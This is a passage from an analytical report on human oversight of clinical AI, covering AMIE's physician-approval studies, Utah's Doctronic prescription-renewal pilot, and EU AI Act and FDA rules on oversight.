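Logging carries risks for clinicians and suppliers as well as patients. Clinicians may worry that managers will use the logs to judge them, and suppliers may worry that someone will use a large collection of inputs and outputs to imitate their model. Noori and colleagues recommend giving clinicians a strong voice in governing the logs and making agreements that protect suppliers. Kellogg and colleagues add that hospitals should involve patients in setting rules on disclosure and consent.

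Incident reports are a simpler way to learn from other hospitals. ECRI, a US patient safety non-profit, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, 2026). By November it had begun to receive reports, and its chief executive said that, under a contract with the FDA, it would also help design a method for assessing how AI devices perform in everyday use (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI*, 2026). He did not give a timetable or name any participating hospitals.

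Such a network needs far less data than MedLog and can warn many hospitals about a fault that one of them has noticed. But, like the VA's incident reports, it can't be used to calculate an error rate. The FDA contract covers AI-enabled devices, and it is unclear whether the resulting method will apply to general-purpose chat tools.

### Uses the hospital doesn't know about

A central team can monitor only the uses of AI it knows about, but a clinician can create a new use in minutes by refining a prompt and may never tell anyone. Kellogg and colleagues suggest rewarding staff who register their private uses, for instance by building those uses into the record system. This gives clinicians a practical reason to register them, although the hospital then needs more staff to assess what they submit.

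Some hospitals block tools instead. Monument Health, which operates in South Dakota and Wyoming, restricted access to OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinical questions from the medical literature. Monument Health had discovered that a physician used the tool with information from more than 100 patient records, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026). The chief information officer then faced objections to the restriction.

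ICT&health also describes a study of 271 million OpenEvidence queries from 952,008 US clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026, or about 285 each. Some of these clinicians probably had their hospital's approval to use the tool. The study did not establish whether the answers were accurate, how often clinicians followed them or whether patients benefited. Monitoring a clinician's private use of an outside tool requires both the questions and answers held by the supplier and the patient's later record held by the hospital.

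Blocking a website protects data on the hospital's network, but clinicians can still open it on their phones. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that MedLog would not record the use of consumer chatbots on personal devices, so its records may understate how much clinicians use AI.

In December 2026, OpenEvidence offered all US hospitals free integration with their record systems (Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). This could bring a lot of private use into systems that hospitals control. But hospitals could monitor this use only if the arrangement gave them access to the questions and answers.

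## Physician approval after an AI consultation

Google has tested an arrangement in which an AI interviews the patient and a physician later approves what the patient is told (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*). The system, AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), runs on Google's general-purpose Gemini models. In earlier simulations, it told patients what might be wrong and what to do about it. The new arrangement requires a physician's approval because diagnosis and treatment are regulated activities for which a licensed professional must remain responsible.

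### How delayed approval works

During the interview, AMIE isn't allowed to give individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to the patient. It can ask a woman whether her stomach pain gets worse after meals, but it can't tell her that she may have an ulcer or needs an endoscopy.

This version of AMIE consists of three programs based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model. The first interviews the patient, starting with general questions. It then forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions that help to tell them apart. At the end it summarises what the patient has said and invites corrections. The second program checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain advice. The third writes a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

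The physician reviews the case in the "clinician cockpit", an interface that Google designed with ten outpatient physicians. It shows the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or request a follow-up consultation. The review can happen hours after the interview, but it is still pre-use review because no diagnosis should reach the patient without a physician's approval.

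The ban on advice lets the physician review the consultation later. If AMIE told a patient at noon to stop taking a drug, a physician who read the transcript at six would be too late. The second program therefore has to recognise advice reliably. It correctly classified 96% of replies in a test that used replies from earlier conversations, labelled by medical students. The boundary between advice and other replies isn't always clear, though, and the three students agreed with one another only 80% of the time.

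### The experiment

Actors playing patients went through each of 60 scenarios three times by text chat, once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the 20 physicians and 20 other clinicians were not allowed to give advice. They wrote their own notes and messages.

Another 20 physicians, with more experience, then reviewed the cases in the cockpit without knowing who had done the interviews. The researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the patient. Finally, 19 independent physicians rated the interviews, the notes and the overseers' decisions. These raters could see the correct diagnosis and the recommended next steps for each scenario.

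| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews that kept to the ban on advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Warning-sign questions covered | 64% | 52% | 40% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Overall result after review rated favourably | 68% | 43% | 35% |

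An automated judge graded the first-choice diagnoses. It was also based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it may have favoured text from that model. But the physician raters also preferred AMIE's diagnoses.

The raters found no AMIE interview that definitely contained individual advice, although with 60 interviews the true rate could be as high as 5%. The doubtful cases were mild. In one, AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed blood pressure log. By contrast, one of the early-career physicians told a pregnant patient taking epilepsy medication that they would order blood tests, before the overseer had agreed to the plan. Only one rater judged each interview, so another rater might have reached different conclusions.

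The comparison puts the clinicians at a disadvantage. Physicians normally discuss possible diagnoses with their patients, and those in the study had not been trained to avoid doing so or to work by text. In Google's own summary of the study, *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, Stutz and Harris (2025) warn against concluding that AMIE is superior to clinicians. The experiment is stronger evidence that AMIE can do this job than that it does the job better than a trained person would.

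### What the physicians' edits achieved

The overseers approved AMIE's message in 56 of the 60 cases, often after editing it. Across all three groups, they thought that about 40% of the sections they reviewed needed a clinically significant change.

The independent raters were less convinced that these edits helped. In AMIE's cases, the edits improved the diagnosis in four scenarios and made it worse in 13. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time, so the evidence that they did harm is borderline. AMIE's diagnoses were also better to begin with, which left more room for them to get worse. Edits improved the diagnosis in 10 of the cases handled by nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and in 12 of those handled by early-career physicians.

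Edits made during the review did improve AMIE's recommendations for follow-up, and Vedadi and colleagues report that the overseers consistently corrected details that AMIE had made up or got wrong. In one case, AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and used its supposed absence to argue against an inflamed gallbladder.

Even so, the raters judged only half of the overseers' final decisions on AMIE's cases to be appropriate. In most of the other cases, they thought the physician should have edited the message differently. Approval makes a physician accountable for the advice, but it did not reliably improve the advice in this experiment.

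The design of the cockpit may be partly to blame. It offered only two choices, sending the message or requesting a follow-up. In interviews, overseers said they also wanted options to phone the patient, schedule a test or call an ambulance. They found editing mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and the billing department at the same time. None had received specific training for the task, and such training might have improved their results.

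### Questions the AI never asked

A physician who approves a case later can check AMIE's note against the transcript, but the transcript contains only the patient's answers to AMIE's questions and whatever else the patient mentioned.

In one published interview, a 47-year-old woman, played by an actor, described burning stomach pain, nausea and vomiting. AMIE asked about her diet, weight, medicines and family history, then summarised her answers and asked whether it had missed anything. She mentioned only then that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, which can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach. AMIE had not asked what the vomit looked like, so if she had not brought it up, the physician would have received a note about stomach pain with nothing to suggest bleeding.

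Reviewers are poor at noticing omissions in drafted messages. An omission is even harder to spot when the missing fact is also absent from the patient's record and only the patient can supply it.

Each scenario came with a list of ten questions about warning signs, and AMIE missed between three and four of them on average, though a good clinician wouldn't ask all ten. The raters, who knew the correct diagnoses, thought AMIE had collected too little information in only four of the 60 cases. AMIE also asked more of the listed questions than the clinicians did.

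This advantage may not carry over to other systems or to spoken consultations. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared primary care physicians with an "AI co-clinician" and another AI system in 120 telehealth consultations. The physicians did at least as well as the co-clinician on every measure. One of the largest gaps was in taking a thorough medical history and asking about symptoms elsewhere in the body. An overseer who relied on the AI's interview would have had trouble noticing this shortfall.

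Software could help by showing the physician which standard questions the AI had left out. In the AMIE study, an automated judge checked each transcript against the scenario's list of warning signs. Real patients have no such list, so a hospital would have to write one for each common complaint, such as stomach pain or headache.

The delay can also be dangerous. When the woman mentioned the coffee grounds, AMIE acknowledged that they could be significant but ended the conversation by telling her to expect instructions by email. Telling her to go to an emergency department would presumably have counted as individual advice. The overseer later added safety information to her message, but a real patient might have been bleeding while the case waited in a queue. A hospital would need to exempt emergencies from the ban or send them to a physician immediately.

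### Consultations per physician-hour

Reviewing one of AMIE's cases took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), an earlier AMIE study. In that study, the researchers told the actors to end each conversation within 20 minutes, so a review would take about 12 minutes if a consultation took the full 20.

A physician can then hold three consultations an hour or review five. But the overseers did not approve the message in four of the 60 cases, and a physician would have to see those patients. If each follow-up also takes 20 minutes, the 60 cases need

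60 × 12 + 4 × 20 = 800 minutes

of physician time, which is 4.5 cases an hour. This is 50% more than without the AI. If consultations lasted only 10 minutes, the figures would be six and nine an hour, and the gain would still be 50%.

The estimate is rough because it compares two experiments with different physicians. It may also be too high. Physicians can probably talk to a patient faster than they can type, so the saving could be much smaller when compared with a phone or video consultation.

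AMIE's notes were considerably longer than the clinicians' notes and took slightly longer to review, and many of the edits simply shortened them. If better notes cut the review to 4 minutes, one physician could cover about 11 cases an hour, including follow-ups. But a physician working at that speed would have little time to think about what the AI had failed to ask.

Good AI drafts don't always save physicians time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts of 24 reports and found them about as good as their own, but reported no significant time saving because they had to verify everything. This may reflect the personal habits of just three physicians, but it suggests that the time saved depends on how much checking a physician is willing to skip.

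### Live supervision in a Boston clinic

Google first tested AMIE with real patients under much closer supervision. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 adults who chatted with a newer version of AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston primary care practice. AMIE could tell patients about possible diagnoses, so safety had to be checked before the conversation ended.

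One of seven internal medicine physicians watched each conversation live over a video call in which the patient shared their screen. The physician had to stop the chat if someone was at risk of harm, if the AI caused the patient serious distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

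None of the physicians had to stop a conversation. By the rule of three, up to 3% of conversations with similar patients could still need to be stopped. The study excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints, and clinic staff had already ruled out a need for emergency care, so the rate could be higher in a broader group. The patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have made them less likely to test the AI's limits. Because no conversation became dangerous, the study can't show how reliably the physicians would have recognised one that did.

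The supervisors stepped in with a remark three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. A physician approving the case later could have handled the last two in the message or the note. The first required an answer from the patient, which was easy to get during the call.

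The clinicians who saw the patients at their appointments were also supposed to receive the transcript and a summary beforehand. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned (27%), they said they hadn't had a chance to read either. AMIE was not connected to the record system, so research staff had to email the transcripts. Some clinicians also found it inefficient to review the same patient twice, once when the transcript arrived and again before the visit. With the cockpit, the patient gets no answer until a physician approves it, so the physician can't skip a case entirely but can still approve one without reading the transcript carefully.

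### Staffing live and delayed supervision

The 20-minute consultation also gives a rough estimate of how many physicians each arrangement needs. Suppose 30 patients start a chat during the same evening hour.

| | Physician holds the consultation | Physician watches the AI live | Physician approves later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician time for 30 patients | 10 hours | 10 hours plus the talks afterwards | 6.7 hours, including two follow-ups |
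| Patients per physician-hour | 3 | Just under 3 | 4.5 |
| Physicians needed that evening | About 10 | About 10 | None, unless there is an emergency |

Having physicians watch one conversation at a time saves them no time. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that their method is resource-intensive and present it as a gold standard for safety oversight. With delayed approval, a single physician could review all 30 cases the next day. This flexibility may be worth more to a hospital than the 50% gain in speed, because the hospital no longer has to staff for its busiest hour.

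A physician who supervised three live chats at once could cover up to nine patients an hour, twice as many as with delayed approval. The Boston study did not test this, and a supervisor reading one chat could miss a dangerous reply in another.

At the French telehealth company Alan, general practitioners oversee the chatbot, Mo, both during and after each conversation. According to Vedadi and colleagues, a practitioner has to rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit them or take over the conversation. At the end, the practitioner reviews the whole transcript and writes a summary for the patient. The 15-minute window lets practitioners follow several conversations, but a practitioner always has to be on duty, and a patient may act on a bad reply before anyone corrects it.

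A hospital could save more time by requiring approval for only some decisions, as in Utah's scheme for AI prescription renewals. Video consultations could reduce the time saved, because an overseer who watched each recording in full would spend as much time as a live supervisor. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), evaluators of simulated consultations reviewed the video recordings as well as the transcripts.

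Using live supervision to prove that a system is safe also takes a lot of physician time. Physicians would have to watch 3,000 conversations without stopping any to lower the upper limit on the share that need stopping from 3% to 0.1%. At 20 minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours. In February 2026, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a larger trial with the US healthcare provider Included Health. The trial will compare Google's conversational AI with standard care for real patients, but the announcement does not specify whether physicians will supervise the conversations live or approve the results later.

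## AI prescription renewals in Utah

With AMIE, a physician must approve every case, even if the system did well on earlier ones. Utah is testing a rule that reduces review as the AI's record grows. The state allows Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant, to renew certain prescriptions for chronic conditions. At first, a physician checks every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. If the results are good enough, physicians will eventually check only a sample.

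Utah's AI office can suspend professional licensing rules for a limited trial if the licensing division agrees. The terms of its trial with Doctronic are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title. The parties signed the 12-month agreement in October 2025, and the state announced it in January 2026.

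### What the AI can renew

A patient proves their identity through an outside verification service, then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose. It also searches Surescripts, a network with dispensing records, for more recent prescriptions. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

The AI then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a dose, and it must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a Doctronic physician.

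The original list has 192 entries, including vitamin D, antidepressants and blood thinners, but no controlled substances. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list also excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion does not cover every drug for which laboratory tests matter. The list omits warfarin but includes the diabetes drug metformin, although the same memo says that kidney tests are relevant to renewing it. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative used in some headache pills.

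### The rule for reducing review

The signed agreement has three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In January, Medical Economics (2026) reported a threshold of 250 reviews per drug class, which differed from the agreement. The state later adopted a similar rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications can enter phase two once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the Office has approved the move.

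The new rule counts prescriptions, while the agreement counted patients. This makes the threshold easier to reach within a group, because one patient may renew several drugs. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says many users come straight back for a second or third prescription, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. If the AI overlooks a patient's kidney disease, it could repeat the mistake in each of that patient's renewals, so 250 prescriptions may provide less evidence than 250 patients.

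Reaching 250 also doesn't show that the AI did well, since a system that physicians often overruled would reach it too, only more slowly. The agreement requires Doctronic to report how often physicians agree with the AI but sets no minimum rate, so the decision depends largely on the Office's judgement.

If the AI continues to refer 28% of requests to physicians, as it did in the first five months, and physicians check 5–10% of the rest, they will see about a third of all requests in phase three. That is much less work than seeing every request, but most of the remaining work will come from the AI's referrals.

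### What 250 clean reviews would show

If 250 reviews find no serious errors, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the serious error rate at 3/250, or 1.2%. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include 120 serious errors. The next 1,000 renewals would include about 12, which in phase two a physician would find only after the pharmacy had the prescription. If reviews of those 1,000 also found no serious errors, the upper limit across all 1,250 reviews would fall to 0.24%, or 24 errors in 10,000 renewals.

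An AI that is not especially safe is also quite likely to complete 250 renewals without a serious error. If it made such an error in one of every 200 renewals on average, its chance of doing so would be 29%.

Setting the threshold for each group is an improvement, because 250 renewals of allergy tablets provide little information about blood thinners. But renewals of one drug can also provide little information about others in the same group. The agreement's list sorts the drugs into nine classes, and the class for preventing blood clots contains aspirin and four stronger drugs. If the state used these classes as its groups and 200 of the 250 prescriptions were for aspirin, the other 50 would leave an upper limit of about 6% for the four stronger drugs together.

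All these limits assume that the reviewing physicians notice every serious error. If they catch only a third, as the physicians in the MedStar experiment did, the limit after 250 reviews with no serious errors found is 3.6%.

Physician review of the phase three sample is more likely to detect common problems than rare ones. Suppose the AI makes 10,000 renewals in a month, with a serious error in one of every 1,000. Physicians would review 500 to 1,000 renewals and see, on average, at most one of the ten errors. The agreement also requires an automated judge to review every conversation, but it sets no minimum sensitivity for the judge.

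### The first five months

Utah published results in May 2026. The table applies the percentages to a hypothetical 1,000 requests, though Fierce Healthcare describes the actual sample as small and gives no case counts.

| | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | 22 |
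| AI referred the case, physician agreed | 193 |
| AI referred the case, physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. Counting cases where a second physician agreed with the AI raises the figure to 97%. The second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so this review could not have lowered the figure. A second review of the approved cases might have raised new objections.

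The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company also supplied the analysis of the disagreements' risk, using a published rating scale. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status update about three months after launch, reports that none of the disagreements rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, but as at the VA, a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. The state has since started an independent review.

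The update also mentions an outside security test that found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The Office replied that safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't address a user who lies to obtain another drug on the list, and reviewing 250 honest patients wouldn't test for that either.

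### Missing records and later patients

The physicians judged each renewal using the information the AI had gathered. If a patient doesn't mention a new diagnosis of kidney disease, the AI and the physician may both approve the drug, and the case will count as agreement. AMIE's interviews had the same weakness.

A full health record could reveal the diagnosis, but Surescripts mainly shows what pharmacies have dispensed. In its memo, the Office considered requiring either access to the record or a video appointment with a clinician. It recommended only encouraging patients to accept one of these, partly because an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also argued that clinicians often approve ordinary renewals with little information. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests after a brief look, and pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill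 without the prescriber's approval.

A 1% error rate would be alarming if doctors made almost no mistakes with renewals, but less so if they made more than the AI. The pilot has no comparison group, so it can't show how the AI's error rate compares with doctors'. According to the memo itself, missing information is most serious in chronic disease, which Doctronic's pilot covers.

Later patients may also differ from the first 250, because people who try an AI service early may be healthier or more comfortable with technology. According to the memo, nobody knows how this self-selection affects the results. A patient's second or third renewal may also be riskier than the first, because more time has passed since a doctor last examined them. The agreement reduces this risk by limiting the number of renewals before another visit.

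Doctronic may also change the AI. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had been too cautious about. If the AI approved all 87 such cases in the table, about 11% of its renewals would be of a kind it had previously referred to a physician. These borderline cases need fresh review, but the agreement doesn't require the AI to return to phase one after a change.

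### Objections and replies

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and argued that every renewal requires a clinical reassessment. The state refused the next day because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That review is a good reason not to stop phase one, but it doesn't justify moving to phase two.

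The American College of Physicians (2026) argued that agreement rates alone don't establish safety and opposed any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported suspension and warned that physicians could end up approving the AI's recommendations without properly reviewing them. It wants records of when physicians reject those recommendations. According to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

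The state has made some concessions. It set up a working group with the board and, in its memo, proposed extra checks for riskier drugs. The AI would ask about bleeding before every renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all reduce clotting, and patients taking them would have to see a physician after about 90 days. The proposal doesn't name ticagrelor, which also reduces clotting and is on Doctronic's list.

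The memo also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Its FAQ now says that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must self-insure or carry malpractice insurance.

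The FAQ also says a physician is accountable for every prescription. But under the agreement, the licensing division won't discipline a physician who had no direct contact with the patient merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, though an injured patient can still sue.

The pilot was still in phase one in late June, according to the American College of Physicians. Its first term ended in October 2026, and it is unclear whether the Office has extended the pilot. The wider programme is growing, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots with three other companies: Legion, Nolla and August AI.

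### How hospitals evaluate new doctors

US hospitals already reduce supervision of new doctors in stages. A hospital first grants a doctor privileges, or permission to provide particular kinds of care. Colleagues then do a focused evaluation by reviewing some of the doctor's cases or watching the doctor work. After that, the hospital moves to continuing evaluation and regularly checks data such as complication rates. A worrying result can lead to another focused evaluation.

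Utah's first two phases resemble the focused evaluation, and the third resembles the continuing evaluation. One possible long-term model in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, is a licence for AI, with a "digital residency" that the state would monitor.

A hospital can judge a new doctor on a fairly small number of cases because the doctor arrives with a degree, years of supervised training and a licence. Doctronic's AI has no equivalent, so its assessment has to depend more on the 250 renewals. A software update can also change how the AI treats every patient at once, whereas a doctor's abilities rarely change overnight. However, Doctronic has to log every decision the AI makes, and it could rerun hundreds of old cases after each update, which no hospital can do with a doctor.

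### Does trust carry over to other tasks?

Hospitals don't assume that a doctor who is good at one procedure will be good at another. A surgeon who has successfully removed gallbladders for years still goes through a focused evaluation before operating independently with a surgical robot.

Doctronic's own figures also give reason for caution. Its application cited a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. In the renewal pilot, the first physician agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations. The two studies measured agreement differently, but a prediction based on the first figure would have greatly underestimated how often the physician disagreed in the pilot.

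Some evidence about renewing one type of drug should apply to others. Renewals of blood pressure tablets and antidepressants use the same identity check and Surescripts search, so a fault in either step would probably affect both. But the clinical questions are different, and a system that reliably asks about dizziness may still fail to recognise that a patient is becoming suicidal.

In principle, a regulator could give partial credit for earlier cases, but nobody can know the right fraction without reviewing many cases of both the earlier and the new kind, which is the work the credit is meant to reduce. For example, if each earlier case counted as a fifth of a new one, 1,000 clean renewals of blood pressure tablets would count as 200 renewals of antidepressants, and physicians would need to review only 50 more.

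Utah currently gives no credit for results from other medication groups or pilots. Each of Doctronic's medication groups has to reach 250 physician-reviewed cases separately, and the renewal pilots with other companies also start with a physician reviewing every case. Nolla's AI has the harder task of diagnosing mild acne and recommending treatment, and Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that such pilots get closer scrutiny. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, still warns of "scope creep", in which approval of one use quickly leads to much wider use (Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*).

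Utah could write its rule only because the pilot covers a single task. Every case is a request to renew a listed drug, and a physician can judge whether the AI should have approved it. Open chat has no such unit to count, and ChatEHR's task labels are unreliable, so Stanford couldn't tell when a task had reached its 250th case.

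## Legal and accreditation rules on human oversight

Utah could write its rule because Doctronic's AI has a known purpose. Medical-device law also assumes that software has a known purpose. Whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker says it is for, and the maker of a general-purpose model may not mention medicine.

### The intended-purpose problem

The US definition of a medical device covers products "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in treating or preventing them (Price, 2026, *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*). European law is similar. The European Commission's (2025) proposal to revise it describes a device as any article, including software, that the manufacturer intends for medical use. Regulators judge that intention from more than the label. According to Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA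 CDS Guidance* (2026), marketing material and sales demonstrations matter as much as the product's technical function.

Suppose a man has a swollen, painful calf after a long flight. His hospital has bought a diagnostic aid that suggests diagnoses from patients' notes. The aid runs on a general-purpose model that its vendor licenses from a large supplier. It suggests a muscle strain and misses a blood clot. At another hospital, a doctor with a similar patient pastes the notes into a general chat tool that runs on the same model, and gets the same wrong answer.

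Because the company says its aid is for diagnosis, in Europe it must put the aid through a medical-device assessment before selling it, then monitor it and report serious incidents. The chat tool's supplier sells it as an assistant for writing and answering questions. It was the doctor who used it for a medical purpose, and device law mostly regulates manufacturers, not doctors. As a result, nobody had to test the chat tool on swollen calves, and the regulator may never receive a report of the clot.

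Price notes that many general-purpose models have uses and outputs much like those of medical devices. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes diagnostic AI in radiology as regulated and generative AI in primary care as often general-purpose and unregulated. The radiology tools therefore get more scrutiny, even though they are narrower and easier to test.

A supplier that sells a hospital edition of its assistant and advertises it for checking medication safety comes close to stating a medical purpose. Hospitals can also take on legal duties through how they use a system. Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, an organisation that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the duties of its provider. A hospital that set up a chat model with the fixed task of diagnosing clots might legally become its provider, while a doctor who typed a one-off question about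 a possible clot probably would not. This gives hospitals an incentive to leave such uses in open chat, where they are hardest to monitor.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. AI in a medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the device, as it usually does for diagnostic software. The Act also lists some uses as high-risk, including emergency patient triage. The diagnostic aid in the example would be high-risk, but the general chat tool would not.

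The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

An inspector can quickly check whether a stop button works, but checking whether overseers are aware of automation bias is harder. That awareness also offers limited protection, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed planted errors. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The MedStar physicians could change or discard every draft, as Article 14 requires, but still missed most of the errors.

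The Article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. There is no equivalent rule for medicine. Two physicians who each independently caught a third of errors would together catch 56%, but would take twice the labour.

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of "deployers", which include hospitals that use a high-risk system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents immediately. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

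IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* suggests that a deployer could show an inspector records of who the reviewer is, what authority that person has to decide, what triggers an intervention, how problems are escalated, and what happened. An organisation chart would not be enough. Such records are easy to check, but they don't show how many errors the reviewer found. Six months is also a short time to keep logs. If a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy and another doctor relies on it a year later, the hospital may already have deleted the log.

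The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers themselves to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Some of the data may come from hospitals. The Article doesn't specify how many outputs to check, how often, or how bad a result must be before the provider acts. Makers of medical devices can include this work in the monitoring that device law already requires.

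### What applies in December 2026

Most of this is not yet in effect. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates.

| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Measures to support staff's understanding of AI (weakened in July 2026) |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated text, for systems sold before August 2026 |
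| 2 August 2027 | Commission specifies where device law can replace AI Act requirements |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance and template for monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The rules for listed uses were originally due to apply in August 2026, and those for medical devices in August 2027. The Commission wanted the new dates to depend on when standards became available, but Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, so it also has no practical effect on medical devices before 2028.

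If a company lawfully sells the first copy of a diagnostic aid before 2 August 2028, it can also keep selling that product without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Replacing the underlying language model would presumably count as a significant change, though the regulation does not say so. Suppliers could therefore have a reason to keep an outdated language model in use.

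Medical devices may also end up with fewer AI Act duties than the text now suggests. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that legislators rejected a plan to take devices out of the direct high-risk regime. But the Commission can now limit specific requirements, including Article 14, where device law gives equal or better protection. The Commission's separate proposal on device law would amend the AI Act's list of product laws.

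Two lesser duties already matter when a doctor uses a general chat tool. The hospital must take steps to help its staff understand AI, although it doesn't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. The supplier must mark AI-generated text so that software can recognise it. This could help the VA, where nobody can tell which notes an AI helped to write, but only if the mark remains when a clinician copies the text into the record.

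### The FDA and clinical decision support

In the United States, even the diagnostic aid might escape device regulation. Congress exempted some software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's notes.
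3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

An aid that analyzed an ultrasound scan of the man's calf would fail the first condition, so it would be a device. An aid that analyzed his notes and listed the reasons for suggesting a strain could meet all four conditions.

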